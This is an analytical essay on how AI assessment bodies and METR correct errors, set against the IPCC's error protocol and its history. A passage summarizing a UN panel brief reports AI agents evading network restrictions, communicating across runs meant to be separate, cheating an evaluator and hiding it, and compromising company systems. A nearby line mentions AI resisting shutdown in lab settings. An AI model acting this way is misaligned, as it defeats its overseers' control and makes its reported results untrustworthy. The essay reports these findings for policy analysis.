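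The project was unusually well placed to notice the problem, because Acemoglu, one of the two people who had publicly told everyone to stop using the paper, was advising it. Its First Key Update, published that same October, lists him as a senior adviser, and Bengio and colleagues also list him as a contributor to the 2026 edition. Even if a later edition had mentioned the problem, readers of the January 2025 edition would still have found an ordinary reference to the paper.

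How much the reference damaged the January edition depends on what it supported. If the paper was one of several productivity studies cited, the writers could delete it and lose nothing. If they used it to show that AI was already speeding up research inside companies, they would have had more trouble, because according to Toner-Rodgers, no other causal study existed.

The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for American lawmakers, had also cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. *The Atlantic*'s podcast Good on Paper had devoted an episode to it on 14 January 2025, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). The magazine's editors handled the problem well by adding a note to the episode's description. They named the paper, reported MIT's statement, gave arXiv's reasons for removing the paper, and said they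 had asked Toner-Rodgers for comment and received no reply.

### METR's mistake in its own measurements

METR, whose measurements the UN panel cites, corrected an error in its own published work. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the agent is expected to complete it 50% of the time.

METR keeps a dated list of changes on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". METR published a fuller explanation 17 days later in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

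To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the *h* and β that best matched the results, but its calculation also included a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. METR had no good reason to push β towards zero, and the penalty made every curve too flat.

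A strong agent passes most of METR's tasks. If the curve fitted to its results is too flat, it falls to one half at a longer task length, and the time horizon comes out too long. Fixing the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A horizon of 12 hours after the fix could have been as long as 15 hours before it.

The mistake had the opposite effect on METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. This horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. It is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 but only a sixteenth if β is 0.5, so a β that is too small makes the 80% horizon too short. The Safety Report may have been using an 80% horizon when it stated in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete coding tasks of about half an hour. If the figure came from METR, it was probably somewhat too low, while METR's better-known 50%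 figures were too high.

METR's explanation is the most informative of these notices. It contains the faulty formula, the correct one, the size and direction of the effect, and a comparison for every model. METR does not say who found the mistake or when, so outsiders cannot tell how long the correction took. The line in the list of changes is much less useful than the post because it gives neither the size nor the direction of the change. Anyone who had quoted an old figure would have had to find the post to learn whether the change mattered.

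METR then looked for other problems, because one clear mistake makes people suspect more. Some of the problems it found were larger than the original mistake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved its results, because the curve became steeper. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

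METR regards both results as consequences of choices that a competent researcher could make differently, and did not call either an error. Most of the alternatives it tried stayed inside its very wide margins of uncertainty. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had also re-estimated many models, because METR had more tasks to test them on. The published numbers therefore changed twice in about five weeks, first because METR had better data and then because it had made a mistake. The dated entries let readers tell the two changes apart.

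### The complaints about the UN panel's report

The UN panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. Within a week, an angry post on the security blog flyingpenguin, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, accused it of serious failures. The security specialist who wrote the post had been disputing Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview since April, and he complains that the panel did not cite his work. He is therefore not a neutral critic, though that doesn't make his criticisms wrong.

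The blogger's best complaint is about a box on dangerous cyber capabilities. He says the panel based its claims about Mythos on three documents, two from Anthropic and one from Mozilla, which was taking part in an Anthropic security programme. The Preliminary Report does rely on Anthropic's account of its own model, and he points out that the panel had warned twenty pages earlier that companies design the tests of their own products. This is a fair criticism of the panel's sourcing, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

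The blogger tries to disprove one of the panel's examples of what Mythos could find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In April the company AISLE reported that it had reproduced Anthropic's showcase discoveries with eight models whose weights anyone can download. The blogger concludes that the panel's example is "False. Disproven."

That conclusion is too strong. By his account, the panel wrote that such flaws were "previously unknown" and had "survived decades of human review". Both statements can be true even if a cheaper model can find the same flaws after Mythos has found them. AISLE's result weakens the suggestion that only the most advanced models could have found them, but how much depends on how much help the cheaper models had in knowing where to look. The panel should probably have mentioned the result, which had been public for about three months, but leaving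 it out was at most a misjudgement about the weight of evidence, not an error of fact.

The remaining complaints are not about errors in the text. The panel issued its summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so many officials could read the conclusions but not the qualifications. Delegates to a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July had five days to study the report. The blogger also objects to a remark by the Secretary-General at the launch. The complaint about languages seems to me the most important in practice, and the panel could address it by translating the full report.

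The panel does not appear to have publicly replied or issued a correction. The blogger suggested that delegates ask the co-chairs whether the next annual report would correct the record.

### Speed and information

| Claim | Who raised the problem | Time to a response | What the publisher told readers | What happened to repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drove 80.83% of ransomware attacks (Siegel and colleagues) | Beaumont, then Hutchins | Apparently days after the criticism spread; seven months after the paper's date | The paper was "being updated" | Two articles uncorrected in mid-2026; TechRadar reported the removal but left its first story alone |
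| An AI tool led to 44% more new materials (Toner-Rodgers) | Acemoglu and Autor | About 100 days from MIT's review to its statement | MIT had no confidence in the data; no reasons given | *The Atlantic* added a full note; the government's page for the Safety Report showed no correction by October 2025 |
| METR's time horizons for recent models, up to 20% lower after the fix | Not disclosed | Unknown; a full explanation came 17 days after the fix | The cause, size and direction of the mistake | Not known |
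| Mythos's discoveries as evidence of dangerous capabilities (UN panel) | The flyingpenguin blogger | No public reply found | Nothing | Not applicable, since no error is established |

MIT Sloan responded quickly but told readers little more than that its paper was being updated. MIT's economics department took months to respond to problems with a different paper, but it told readers that the university had no confidence in it. This difference may partly explain why *The Atlantic* corrected its episode and the technology sites did not correct their articles. An editor can add a statement of no confidence to an old story, but may decide to wait if a paper is being updated, and MIT Sloan's update never seems to have come. This can't be the whole explanation, because TechRadar knew exactly what was wrong with the ransomware figure and still left its first article unchanged.

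Removing a paper also makes its claims harder to check. Someone who finds the 80% figure in an old article can no longer follow the link and see that it came from simply adding up the attacks of eight groups. An archived copy survives, but a reader has to know to look for it. By contrast, METR kept its old method available beside the new one, so anyone can check what changed.

The Toner-Rodgers case is the most awkward for assessment bodies because no journal had published the paper, so none could retract it. MIT had to announce its loss of confidence on a department web page instead. A body that cites preprints cannot count on a formal retraction to warn it, so it has to keep checking its references after publishing a report.

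## The case for a formal error procedure

Supporters of a formal error procedure want an assessment body to decide how it will handle mistakes before anyone finds one. Once a mistake becomes public, the people who know most about it are the staff who made it, who are embarrassed, and the body's leaders, who may already have defended it. If written rules set who receives a complaint, who judges it and by when, nobody needs courage to start an inquiry, and critics get an answer whether or not the leaders respect them. The rules also help with unfair accusations, because the leaders can handle these through the usual steps instead of arguing in public or giving in to pressure.

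The history of the 2035 claim gives this view a good deal of support. When Bagla told Pachauri in November 2009 that a glaciologist thought the date was wrong, Pachauri could reply that he had nothing to add. The protocol that the IPCC adopted eighteen months later would have required him to pass the complaint on and somebody to answer it.

### What the InterAcademy Council found

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Twelve experts carried out the review under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, with contributions from more than 400 people. Their report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), judged the IPCC's process successful overall. But it noted criticism of the IPCC's "slow and inadequate responses" to reported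 errors, and agreed that the IPCC had struggled to respond.

Shapiro's committee attributed much of the difficulty to the IPCC's structure. The member governments made every major decision at their annual meeting. Between meetings the IPCC relied on its Bureau, a group of about 30 elected scientists that had limited powers and seldom met. An improvised Executive Team of senior officers conferred every month, but it lacked authority, and others in the IPCC sometimes ignored or overturned its decisions. It isn't clear that the officers had the power to change the glacier paragraph, which may help to explain why their statement of January 2010 expressed regret about it but left it as it was.

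The committee recommended a small Executive Committee that could approve minor corrections and respond to errors between the IPCC's annual meetings. Three members of the Executive Committee would be independent, including people from outside climate science. The review committee also wanted a full-time executive director who could speak for the IPCC, and guidelines on who else could speak for it.

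The detailed procedure for errors came from inside the IPCC. Its Bureau discussed the idea in May 2010, while the review was starting. Christopher Field and Vicente Barros, who by then led the working group responsible for the glacier chapter, wrote a draft, which the IPCC (2010) circulated in October. The IPCC (2011) adopted a longer version the following May. At the same meeting, the governments created an Executive Committee, whose terms of reference include issues too urgent to wait for the next session (IPCC, 2011).

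### What counts as an error

The IPCC protocol, amended in October 2013 (IPCC, 2013), applies only to errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Nobody can use it to add knowledge that appeared after the report's literature cut-off date, or to argue for a different opinion or a new interpretation of the evidence. Critics can use it to add a source only if the source bears directly on an error of fact. Within those limits, it covers errors from typing mistakes to complicated problems of sourcing and analysis.

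These exclusions are sensible for a body that publishes a full assessment every six or seven years. Without them, its volunteers would spend the years between assessments revising old reports to match new papers, and critics who had lost an argument during drafting could reopen it after publication.

The 2035 claim would have passed the test easily, since a glaciologist could have spotted the mistake in 2006. METR's regularization mistake would pass too. The test is designed to exclude outdated findings and forecasts that were reasonable when made. Most complaints about the weight of evidence would fail because they are differences of opinion. The flyingpenguin blogger's complaint about AISLE's results, for example, would probably count as a request to add a source.

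The test is hard to apply when an error comes from a source, because authors who copy an official figure correctly have some claim to have done their job. In February 2010 the Dutch parliament derided the IPCC over a figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, although the Dutch government had supplied the information. RealClimate (2010) doubted whether the IPCC had made an error at all, since about 60% of the country lies below high water during storms and 30% lies below mean sea level.

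The AI cases divide similarly. A careful reader could have spotted the flaw in the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, so repeating its 80% figure in an assessment would have been an avoidable error. The Toner-Rodgers paper is a harder case, because MIT disowned it only after the January 2025 Safety Report had cited it. Under a literal reading of the IPCC's test, MIT's announcement would count as new information, and the reference would stay unchanged until the next edition. That is fair to the writers, but it doesn't help an official relying on the passage.

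### The route a claim takes

Anyone can report a suspected error to the e-mail address on the IPCC's errata page. If someone else in the organisation receives the claim, they have to forward it to the Secretariat, the IPCC's small permanent staff in Geneva. The Secretariat logs the claim, acknowledges it and sends it to the current co-chairs of the relevant working group, who are often not the people who led it when the report came out.

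The co-chairs and their working group's Bureau then decide whether to act. They can dismiss a claim only by consensus, which is probably the protocol's best feature because one member who thinks the claim deserves attention can block its dismissal. If they don't dismiss the claim, the co-chairs ask the coordinating lead authors, the scientists responsible for the chapter, whether they agree that the chapter contains an error.

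If the authors agree, the rest of the procedure can be quick. Support staff correct typographical errors themselves. For anything more serious, the authors write an erratum and the Bureau approves it. If the authors lack the expertise, the co-chairs and Bureau appoint a review team of at least two outside experts and one of the authors. The team has two months to propose a text.

If the authors deny the error, they have to explain in writing why the text is right. The co-chairs appoint an Initial Review Group of two Bureau members and at least one author from the current assessment, or an uninvolved expert if no such author is available. If this group sides with the original authors, they write a short explanation, the Bureau approves it, and the Secretariat informs the person who complained. If the group finds an error and cannot agree with the authors, the IPCC's chair appoints an Independent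 Review Committee. It has at least three experts, none of whom helped draft the chapter or served as a Bureau member or lead author on the old or current assessment.

Even this committee cannot impose a correction. If it finds an error and the authors still object, the chair signs a contested erratum, which reports the claim and states that the IPCC cannot resolve the matter until it next assesses the subject. A reader of this notice might reasonably assume that experts were divided, when three independent experts had all found a mistake and only the authors disagreed.

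Field and Barros had proposed a stronger draft, in which the independent committee would have written the erratum itself and only the IPCC's current officers would have had to approve it. The adopted version in effect gives the authors a veto over a plain correction, which weakens the main argument for having fixed rules. The IPCC also dropped the draft's plan to publish an explanation whenever reviewers found no error. But the final protocol lets anyone start the process, while the draft would have allowed only senior IPCC scientists to do so.

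Corrections to a Summary for Policymakers need further approval. If the mistake comes from a chapter, the IPCC has to finish dealing with the chapter first. The officers and authors then agree on an erratum for the Summary and submit it to the member governments, which meet about once a year. To save time, the governments can let the Executive Committee approve the erratum or leave it for a later session.

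### Eight months for a disputed chapter

The protocol sets time limits for only some of these steps. The table shows the longest route for a claim about a chapter, using the current text and the IPCC's earlier version.

| Step | Limit in 2011 | Limit since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs and Bureau decide whether to act | None | None |
| Authors explain why the text is right | None | None |
| Co-chairs appoint the Initial Review Group | Two weeks | Two months |
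| The group reports | Two weeks | Two months |
| Bureau, authors and group try to agree | None | None |
| Chair appoints the Independent Review Committee | One month | Two months |
| The committee proposes what to do | One month | Two months |
| Authors draft an erratum and the Bureau approves it, or the officers draft a contested erratum | None | None |
| Total of the stated limits | About three months | Eight months |

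A claim that uses all the time allowed would therefore take at least eight months. The committee's two months may not start until it has decided that there is an error. If the authors and officers also disagreed about the Summary for Policymakers, that dispute could take another eight months, and the Synthesis Report could add eight more. The limits would then total two years, but this is an extreme case, since people who have lost an argument over a chapter would not often repeat it over the summary.

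The IPCC extended the protocol's deadlines because it kept missing them. In a review of the protocol, the IPCC (2013) counted 26 uses since May 2011, roughly one a month. The Executive Committee thought the protocol was working very well but found the deadlines "very difficult to meet". People were hard to reach, conference calls were hard to arrange, and few experts wanted to serve on review groups. The governments could have appointed reviewers in advance or hired more staff, but the IPCC (2013) changed every deadline to two months instead.

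It is hard to tell from this review how well the protocol was working. The Executive Committee was assessing a system it oversaw, and it did not report how many of the 26 claims were right, how many led to errata or how long they took. It did record that the IPCC had communicated promptly with the claimants in every case, which was an improvement on 2009.

An eight-month wait may be tolerable in climate science. The IPCC published its report on the effects of climate change in 2007 and the next one in 2014, so the wait is about a tenth of the time between editions. The Safety Report's first two full editions came out about a year apart. If a critic had challenged a sentence in the February 2026 edition that March, and the writers had disputed the complaint to the end, readers could have waited until November for a decision. By then, at the pace of improvement the UN panel cited in July, AI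 systems would have been able to complete software tasks two to four times as long, so even an accurate correction might have been of little use.

A dispute that took the full time the protocol now allows would also last about five times as long as the 46-day delay over the glacier claim.

### A complaint about climate sensitivity

In July 2011, two months after the IPCC adopted the protocol, British researcher Nic Lewis accused the panel of distorting a study. His complaint, which Climate Audit's *Nic Lewis on IPCC Climate Sensitivity* (2011) summarizes, shows why the definition of an error matters.

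Lewis was concerned with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In a 2006 paper, Forster and Gregory had estimated it from observations. They first estimated a quantity *Y*, roughly the extra heat that the Earth sends back to space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity *S* then follows by division:

*S* = *F* / *Y*

where *F* is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide would trap. The IPCC's 2007 report showed their result in a chart beside those of other studies. To make the studies comparable, the chapter's authors restated it using a uniform prior in *S*, meaning that before looking at the data they treated every value of *S* within a range as equally likely.

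Giving every value of *S* equal weight favours high values, although it sounds neutral. Forster and Gregory's method in effect treated every value of *Y* as equally likely. Because *S* has *Y* in its denominator, this gave each value of *S* a starting weight proportional to 1/*S*². Switching to equal weights for *S* multiplies the relative weight of each value by *S*². The weight of a 6°C sensitivity relative to a 3°C one therefore rises fourfold, and the chart shows a greater chance of extreme warming than the original paper did. Lewis called the result "distorted and misleading".

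The authors had disclosed that they used uniform priors unless they specified otherwise. Reviewers had also raised the subject before publication. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, commented on a draft that uniform priors could decisively affect the upper limits on sensitivity. The authors replied that the studies in that section used several kinds of evidence, so the prior had only a marginal influence. Lewis thought Mann was mostly worried about a different problem, the cut-off at the top of the range, but the exchange at least shows that the authors knew the choice of prior was controversial.

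Lewis's complaint would pass the avoidability test, because everything he relied on was available in 2007. Whether he had found an error of accuracy is harder to decide, and two careful officers could disagree. If the chart was meant to report what Forster and Gregory had found, it misreported their findings. If it was legitimate to put all the studies on a common statistical basis, Lewis had a different opinion about statistics, which the protocol excludes.

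The InterAcademy Council's list of officers shows that by 2011 Francis Zwiers was a vice-chair of the working group that would have received a formal claim. Stephen McIntyre, who runs Climate Audit and is a persistent critic of the IPCC, identified Zwiers and Hegerl as the chapter's coordinating lead authors and noted that both had helped to write the study the chart cited for its method. The protocol does not require Bureau members to stand aside when a complaint is about their own chapter, though Zwiers might well have done so anyway.

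It is unclear whether Lewis filed a formal claim as well as publishing his objection, or what answer he received if he did. Outsiders can't check, because the IPCC logs claims on a protected website. A published erratum would show that a claim had succeeded, but a rejected claim may leave no public trace.

### A correction to a summary

A dispute about African farming ended in a correction. In early 2010, critics attacked the 2007 Synthesis Report for stating that by 2020 yields from rain-fed farming in some countries "could be reduced by up to 50%". Readers would naturally have blamed the whole loss on climate change, since that was the report's subject.

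The IPCC's *Errata* (4 November 2013), a list of corrections to the Synthesis Report, adds "as a consequence of climate variability and change" after what is almost certainly the same "50%". The addition matters because it attributes the loss partly to variability, which includes the ordinary swings in weather that farmers would face without any global warming. The list makes the change in both the Summary for Policymakers and the body of the report, so the IPCC can evidently amend text that governments have approved.

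However, the correction may have been slow. The list appeared three years and nine months after the public argument, although the IPCC may have agreed to the change earlier. The entry also gives only the new words and their location, so a reader who didn't know the history couldn't tell why the IPCC added them, or that the uncorrected sentence had overstated the role of climate change.

### How the IPCC publishes corrections

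In April 2013 the IPCC's Executive Committee decided that the IPCC would keep the original file of a report unchanged as the official record and list corrections separately. The IPCC would also offer a "working version" with the same text, plus flags at the relevant places that contained the corrections or linked to them. The committee proposed to begin with the fifth assessment and two recent special reports.

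This is a good design because historians can still see what governments read, while people using the report today get a warning at the faulty sentence. But the warning appears only in the working version, so someone who downloads the official file or finds a copy on another website sees the error without a warning.

According to the IPCC's current fact sheet, revised in January 2024, the IPCC posts errata on its websites once the process has ended. A short explanation of the error "may also be posted", so explaining a correction is optional. The fact sheet leaves out the Initial Review Group and goes straight to the independent committee, which suggests the full procedure is hard to summarize.

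The IPCC's officers discussed the protocol again in 2026, as part of a review of all its rules. According to papers that the IPCC (2026) prepared for a meeting in Bangkok that March, Germany complained that the IPCC publishes errors inconsistently across its reports and that its rapid-response process lacks transparency. Germany also wanted governments that submit corrections to be told if the IPCC changes the wording. The IPCC's chair suggested replacing "typographical" with "editorial" in the step that lets staff fix trivial mistakes. At present, correcting a caption that describes the wrong line in a graph requires the more demanding procedure, which involves the authors and the Bureau.

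The Bureau did not make the protocol one of its 12 priority topics, and the papers list Germany's complaints among those not to forward to the governments. Even the chair's modest change therefore had no obvious route to a decision at that meeting.

### What the AI bodies have in writing

The UK government's 2024 rules for the Safety Report cover disagreement only up to the day of publication. They provide no address for reporting an error, no definition of one and no deadline for a reply. The secretariat's listed duties end with helping to make the report suitable for policymakers.

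The government's planned revision of these rules was the obvious opportunity to add an error procedure. The resolution that created the UN panel also lacks one. Both bodies may have informal ways of handling complaints, but critics cannot require them to follow these.

The IPCC's protocol would not transfer directly to either the Safety Report or the UN panel, because it relies on new officers to judge work that their predecessors supervised. At the Safety Report, Bengio would rule on complaints about sentences he had approved. The UN panel's members serve three-year terms and report annually, so they would usually be judging their own work too. Because Bengio co-chairs the panel, it would also be a poor outside referee for the Safety Report.

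### Delay, self-judgement and secrecy

The most obvious objection to a formal procedure is that it is slow. Its defenders can fairly reply that the eight months apply only when the authors refuse to admit an error, that simple corrections need no committee, and that the IPCC was slow in 2009 without any procedure. But the procedure sets a deadline only for appointing a committee, not for deciding whether a complaint deserves one, so the co-chairs could leave a complaint undecided indefinitely without breaking the rules.

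A deeper objection is that the authors still judge their own case. Defenders usually reply that the authors know the evidence better than anyone and that the IPCC depends on unpaid scientists, who might stop volunteering if officials could rewrite their chapters. That is a good reason to consult the authors first and publish their side of the argument, but a weaker reason to let them block a correction after two groups of reviewers have found a mistake. Scientists also have expert knowledge of their own journal articles, but a journal's editor can still publish a correction when an article contains an error.

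There are respectable reasons to keep a claim of error private while somebody examines it, but they don't explain why the outcome should stay private afterwards. Climate scientists received a great deal of abuse in 2010, and a public list of accusations could have given hostile bloggers space on an official website. Critics inside the field may also prefer to report a colleague's mistake quietly. The 2011 decision requires the Executive Committee to report to governments only on errors that the IPCC has corrected, so even governments need not learn how many complaints the IPCC rejected or why.

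Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the IPCC rejects complaints because they are weak or because they are inconvenient. Publishing the reasons would often help the IPCC. If it had a convincing answer to Lewis, for example, other statisticians could have read it.

### A shorter procedure for AI reports

The IPCC's experience suggests that an AI assessment body could most easily save time in finding reviewers. It could recruit perhaps six outside experts when it publishes a report and ask them to remain available until the next one. Two of them could judge each disputed claim. The secretariat might have one week to sort complaints and fix simple slips, the writers one week to respond, and the reviewers three weeks to decide, so a disputed claim would take about five weeks. Some disputes, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion, would need longer, and the body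 could then publish a new date and the reason for the delay.

The writers should be able to reply to a correction but not veto it. The Safety Report already lets a dissenting member of its advisory panel add a footnote, and writers who disagreed with a correction could do the same. Readers would then see both the reviewers' finding and the objection, which is more informative than a contested erratum.

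The definition of an error would also need to change. The IPCC's test combines the question of whether a passage is unreliable with the question of whether its writers could have known, and an AI body should separate the two. If a source is discredited after publication, the body should mark the passage and, if the writers were not at fault, say so in the notice. It could still exclude ordinary differences of opinion. Outdated findings need a different remedy, because sending each one through two reviewers would take up nearly all of the body's time.

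Under an IPCC rule worth copying, the Secretariat stores sources that are not publicly available so that it can investigate complaints later. AI reports cite many web pages and preprints that are public at publication but that their owners may later remove, as MIT Sloan did with its ransomware paper. A body that kept a dated copy of everything it cited could check what its writers had seen.

A public register should list every closed claim, including rejected ones, with the decision and a short reason. The body could leave out the claimant's name on request. If AI reports attracted complaints at the IPCC's early rate of about one a month, keeping the register would take little work. They might attract many more, because a chatbot can produce a plausible list of objections to a 220-page report in minutes. The secretariat could answer duplicates together and require each claim to identify a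 sentence and the evidence against it.

Someone would also need the authority to approve corrections to a summary. For the Safety Report, the Chair could keep that authority but be required to publish any decision to overrule the reviewers. For the UN panel, seeking broad consensus among 40 people over every wrong number would be impractical. It could delegate approval to a few members who had not worked on the passage, much as the IPCC's governments can delegate to the Executive Committee. Bengio should probably stand aside whenever a complaint to one body concerns a claim taken from the other.

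## The case for updates between full reports, and whether they correct errors

The IPCC's error protocol excludes knowledge that appears after a report's cut-off date. The same rule in an AI report would leave uncorrected much of what misleads readers a year later, because many of the misleading sentences were right when the experts wrote them. Supporters of interim updates would have the assessment body issue short reports between full editions, and readers would go to the newest one for the current position.

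The people who run the International AI Safety Report argued for updates between full reports when they introduced them. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio and the lead writers of the 2026 edition, Clare and Prunkl, gave the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models were new when the first full edition came out in January 2025, and it was unclear how much they would matter. By October, millions of people used them every day.

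They also argued that people get used to a new ability within months and stop noticing it, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving. A series of dated reports would help, since an official could look up what experts found remarkable six months earlier.

Both assessment bodies also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Research on AI is already somewhat old by the time an expert reviews it, and a yearly schedule can add another twelve months. Updates between full reports can shorten only this second delay.

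### The Key Updates of 2025

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025. PR Newswire's announcement, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), promised "shorter, focused reports on critical developments". This one covered what AI systems could do and what that meant for risk. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems had improved since the start of the year from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. Their success rate at reproducing real software vulnerabilities with a working attack on the first attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30%. On realistic workplace tasks such as simulated customer service, they still succeeded less than 40% of the time.

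The most useful finding for governments was probably that developers had made this progress largely without bigger training runs. It gave officials who planned to identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them a reason to reconsider. The Key Update reported this 111 days before the 2026 edition made a similar point.

The second Key Update followed on 25 November and covered risk management. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) lists technical methods for making AI systems more reliable among the update's subjects. The update reported that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks for their most advanced models had more than doubled during 2025.

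The updates were short, but outsiders contributed to them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page about the October report, names Australia's representative on the advisory panel and four Australian organisations that took part. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* credits three outside researchers for comments and another person for quality control and citation formatting, which provide modest protection against slips.

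The timing of the Key Updates was less impressive. They appeared 259 and 300 days after the first full edition, and the next full edition followed on day 370, only ten weeks after the second update. In August 2025, readers had nothing newer from the same writers than the January edition, although the task lengths METR measured for AI systems had roughly tripled by then.

No Key Update seems to have followed the February 2026 edition. The Australian department, which last revised its pages on 1 June 2026, still described the November report as the second of two. On the previous year's schedule, the next update would have appeared around 20 October 2026. The lack of an update arguably strengthens the argument for having them, since AI changed a great deal in those months. But a government can't plan around updates that come only in some years.

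### The UN panel's first thematic brief

In its Preliminary Report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to update the text "progressively throughout the year" and to issue thematic briefs on developments as they arose. The UN Innovation Network's page *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* repeats the promise word for word. The promise could mean that the panel will revise the July report or only that it will publish more documents.

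So far, updates between full reports seem to have meant briefs on recent events. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events it examined had ended. According to the brief's page, they took place between May and July. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it made no recommendations.

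The brief shows that an update can work well for reporting new evidence quickly. In July the panel had written that AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". The incident was already under way when that report came out. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Without the brief, governments would not have heard this from the panel until its next annual report. That report is due in time for the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to 3 and 4 May 2027.

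Publishing quickly has so far caused only minor problems. The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", a label the UN uses for texts that its editors have not finished with. The press release prints the same sentence twice in a quotation from Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel. The repetition is harmless, but a team that missed it may also miss a wrong number.

The panel also said it will post revised versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below. This is sensible because old links will lead to the current text and readers can still find the original. The panel does not seem to have posted a revision yet. The page lists the 21 September file as the current version, and Tucker and colleagues linked to a file marked "Version 1" when they criticized the brief on 6 October.

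Some of their criticisms would be a good test of the arrangement. For example, they object that the panel described agents as having "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, after warning readers that words such as "goal" and "try" did not imply humanlike minds. An editor could replace "willingly" with a plain account of what the agents did without changing any finding. If the panel makes such a change, readers will want to know that it did and why. A sentence or two on what changed would be much more useful to them than a list of versions, since few will compare two long files line by line.

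### Half an hour in February, 27 hours in November

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could "now reliably complete" coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. On 20 November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Agents improved enormously in those nine months, but by less than the 54-fold difference between the two figures, because the figures use different standards of success.

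METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and few employers would call an agent reliable if it failed half the time. The February sentence gives no percentage, but earlier figures suggest that it refers to a success rate of about 80%. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited a study that put the 50% horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025 and at over two hours in August. Those horizons are roughly four times the "reliable" ones of 10 minutes and half an hour. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is exactly four times the 80% horizon when β, the steepness of the curve, is 1.

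| Period | Task length at 50% success | Task length at "reliable" success, probably 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 40 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| August 2025 (50%) and February 2026 (reliable) | Over 2 hours | About half an hour |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Perhaps 1 hour 40 minutes to 7 hours |

The last entry is an estimate that applies METR's formula to the 27-hour figure with β between 0.5 and 1. It is rough because β varies between models and METR had moved to new, harder tasks. By this estimate, the length of task agents could do reliably grew between 3-fold and 14-fold after the February edition. METR's trend gives a similar result, since METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing nearly 6-fold in nine months.

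The February sentence is therefore an outdated finding. An expert could reasonably have written it from the evidence available at the time, and nothing suggests that the writers misread a source. It is still true, since an agent that can finish a seven-hour task can presumably finish some half-hour ones. But the word "now" is misleading, because anyone reading the sentence in December will naturally take it to mean December.

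The sentence needs only a dated note beside it with the newer figure and its success rate. Bengio and colleagues did something similar for the previous year's number when they wrote "up from under 10 minutes a year ago", which gives readers the old value, the new one and the time between them. An erratum would wrongly imply that the writers had made a mistake in February, and replacing half an hour with 27 hours would attribute to them a figure that nobody had yet measured.

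The sentence may have gone out of date very quickly. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of 45 minutes to 3 hours. Governments could have learned this from an update that spring. Estimates of the pace also go out of date. In July the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate was under four months.

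### What a new report leaves uncorrected

The main objection to relying on updates is that publishing new text does not withdraw the old text. If a body publishes a wrong figure in January and the correct one in October without mentioning the mistake, a reader who sees both can't tell whether the world changed or the experts were wrong. A reader who sees only the January report doesn't learn that the figure has changed. This is a nuisance when a finding is outdated, but it is more serious when the finding was wrong, because the body has never told anyone to stop using it.

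The Safety Report's updates seem to have worked this way. The two Key Updates and the publicity for them described new developments and evidence, and mentioned no error in the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition opens with a page headed "Key developments since the 2025 Report". Its seven entries all concern changes in AI, in its use or in how companies manage it. The table of contents has no heading for corrections.

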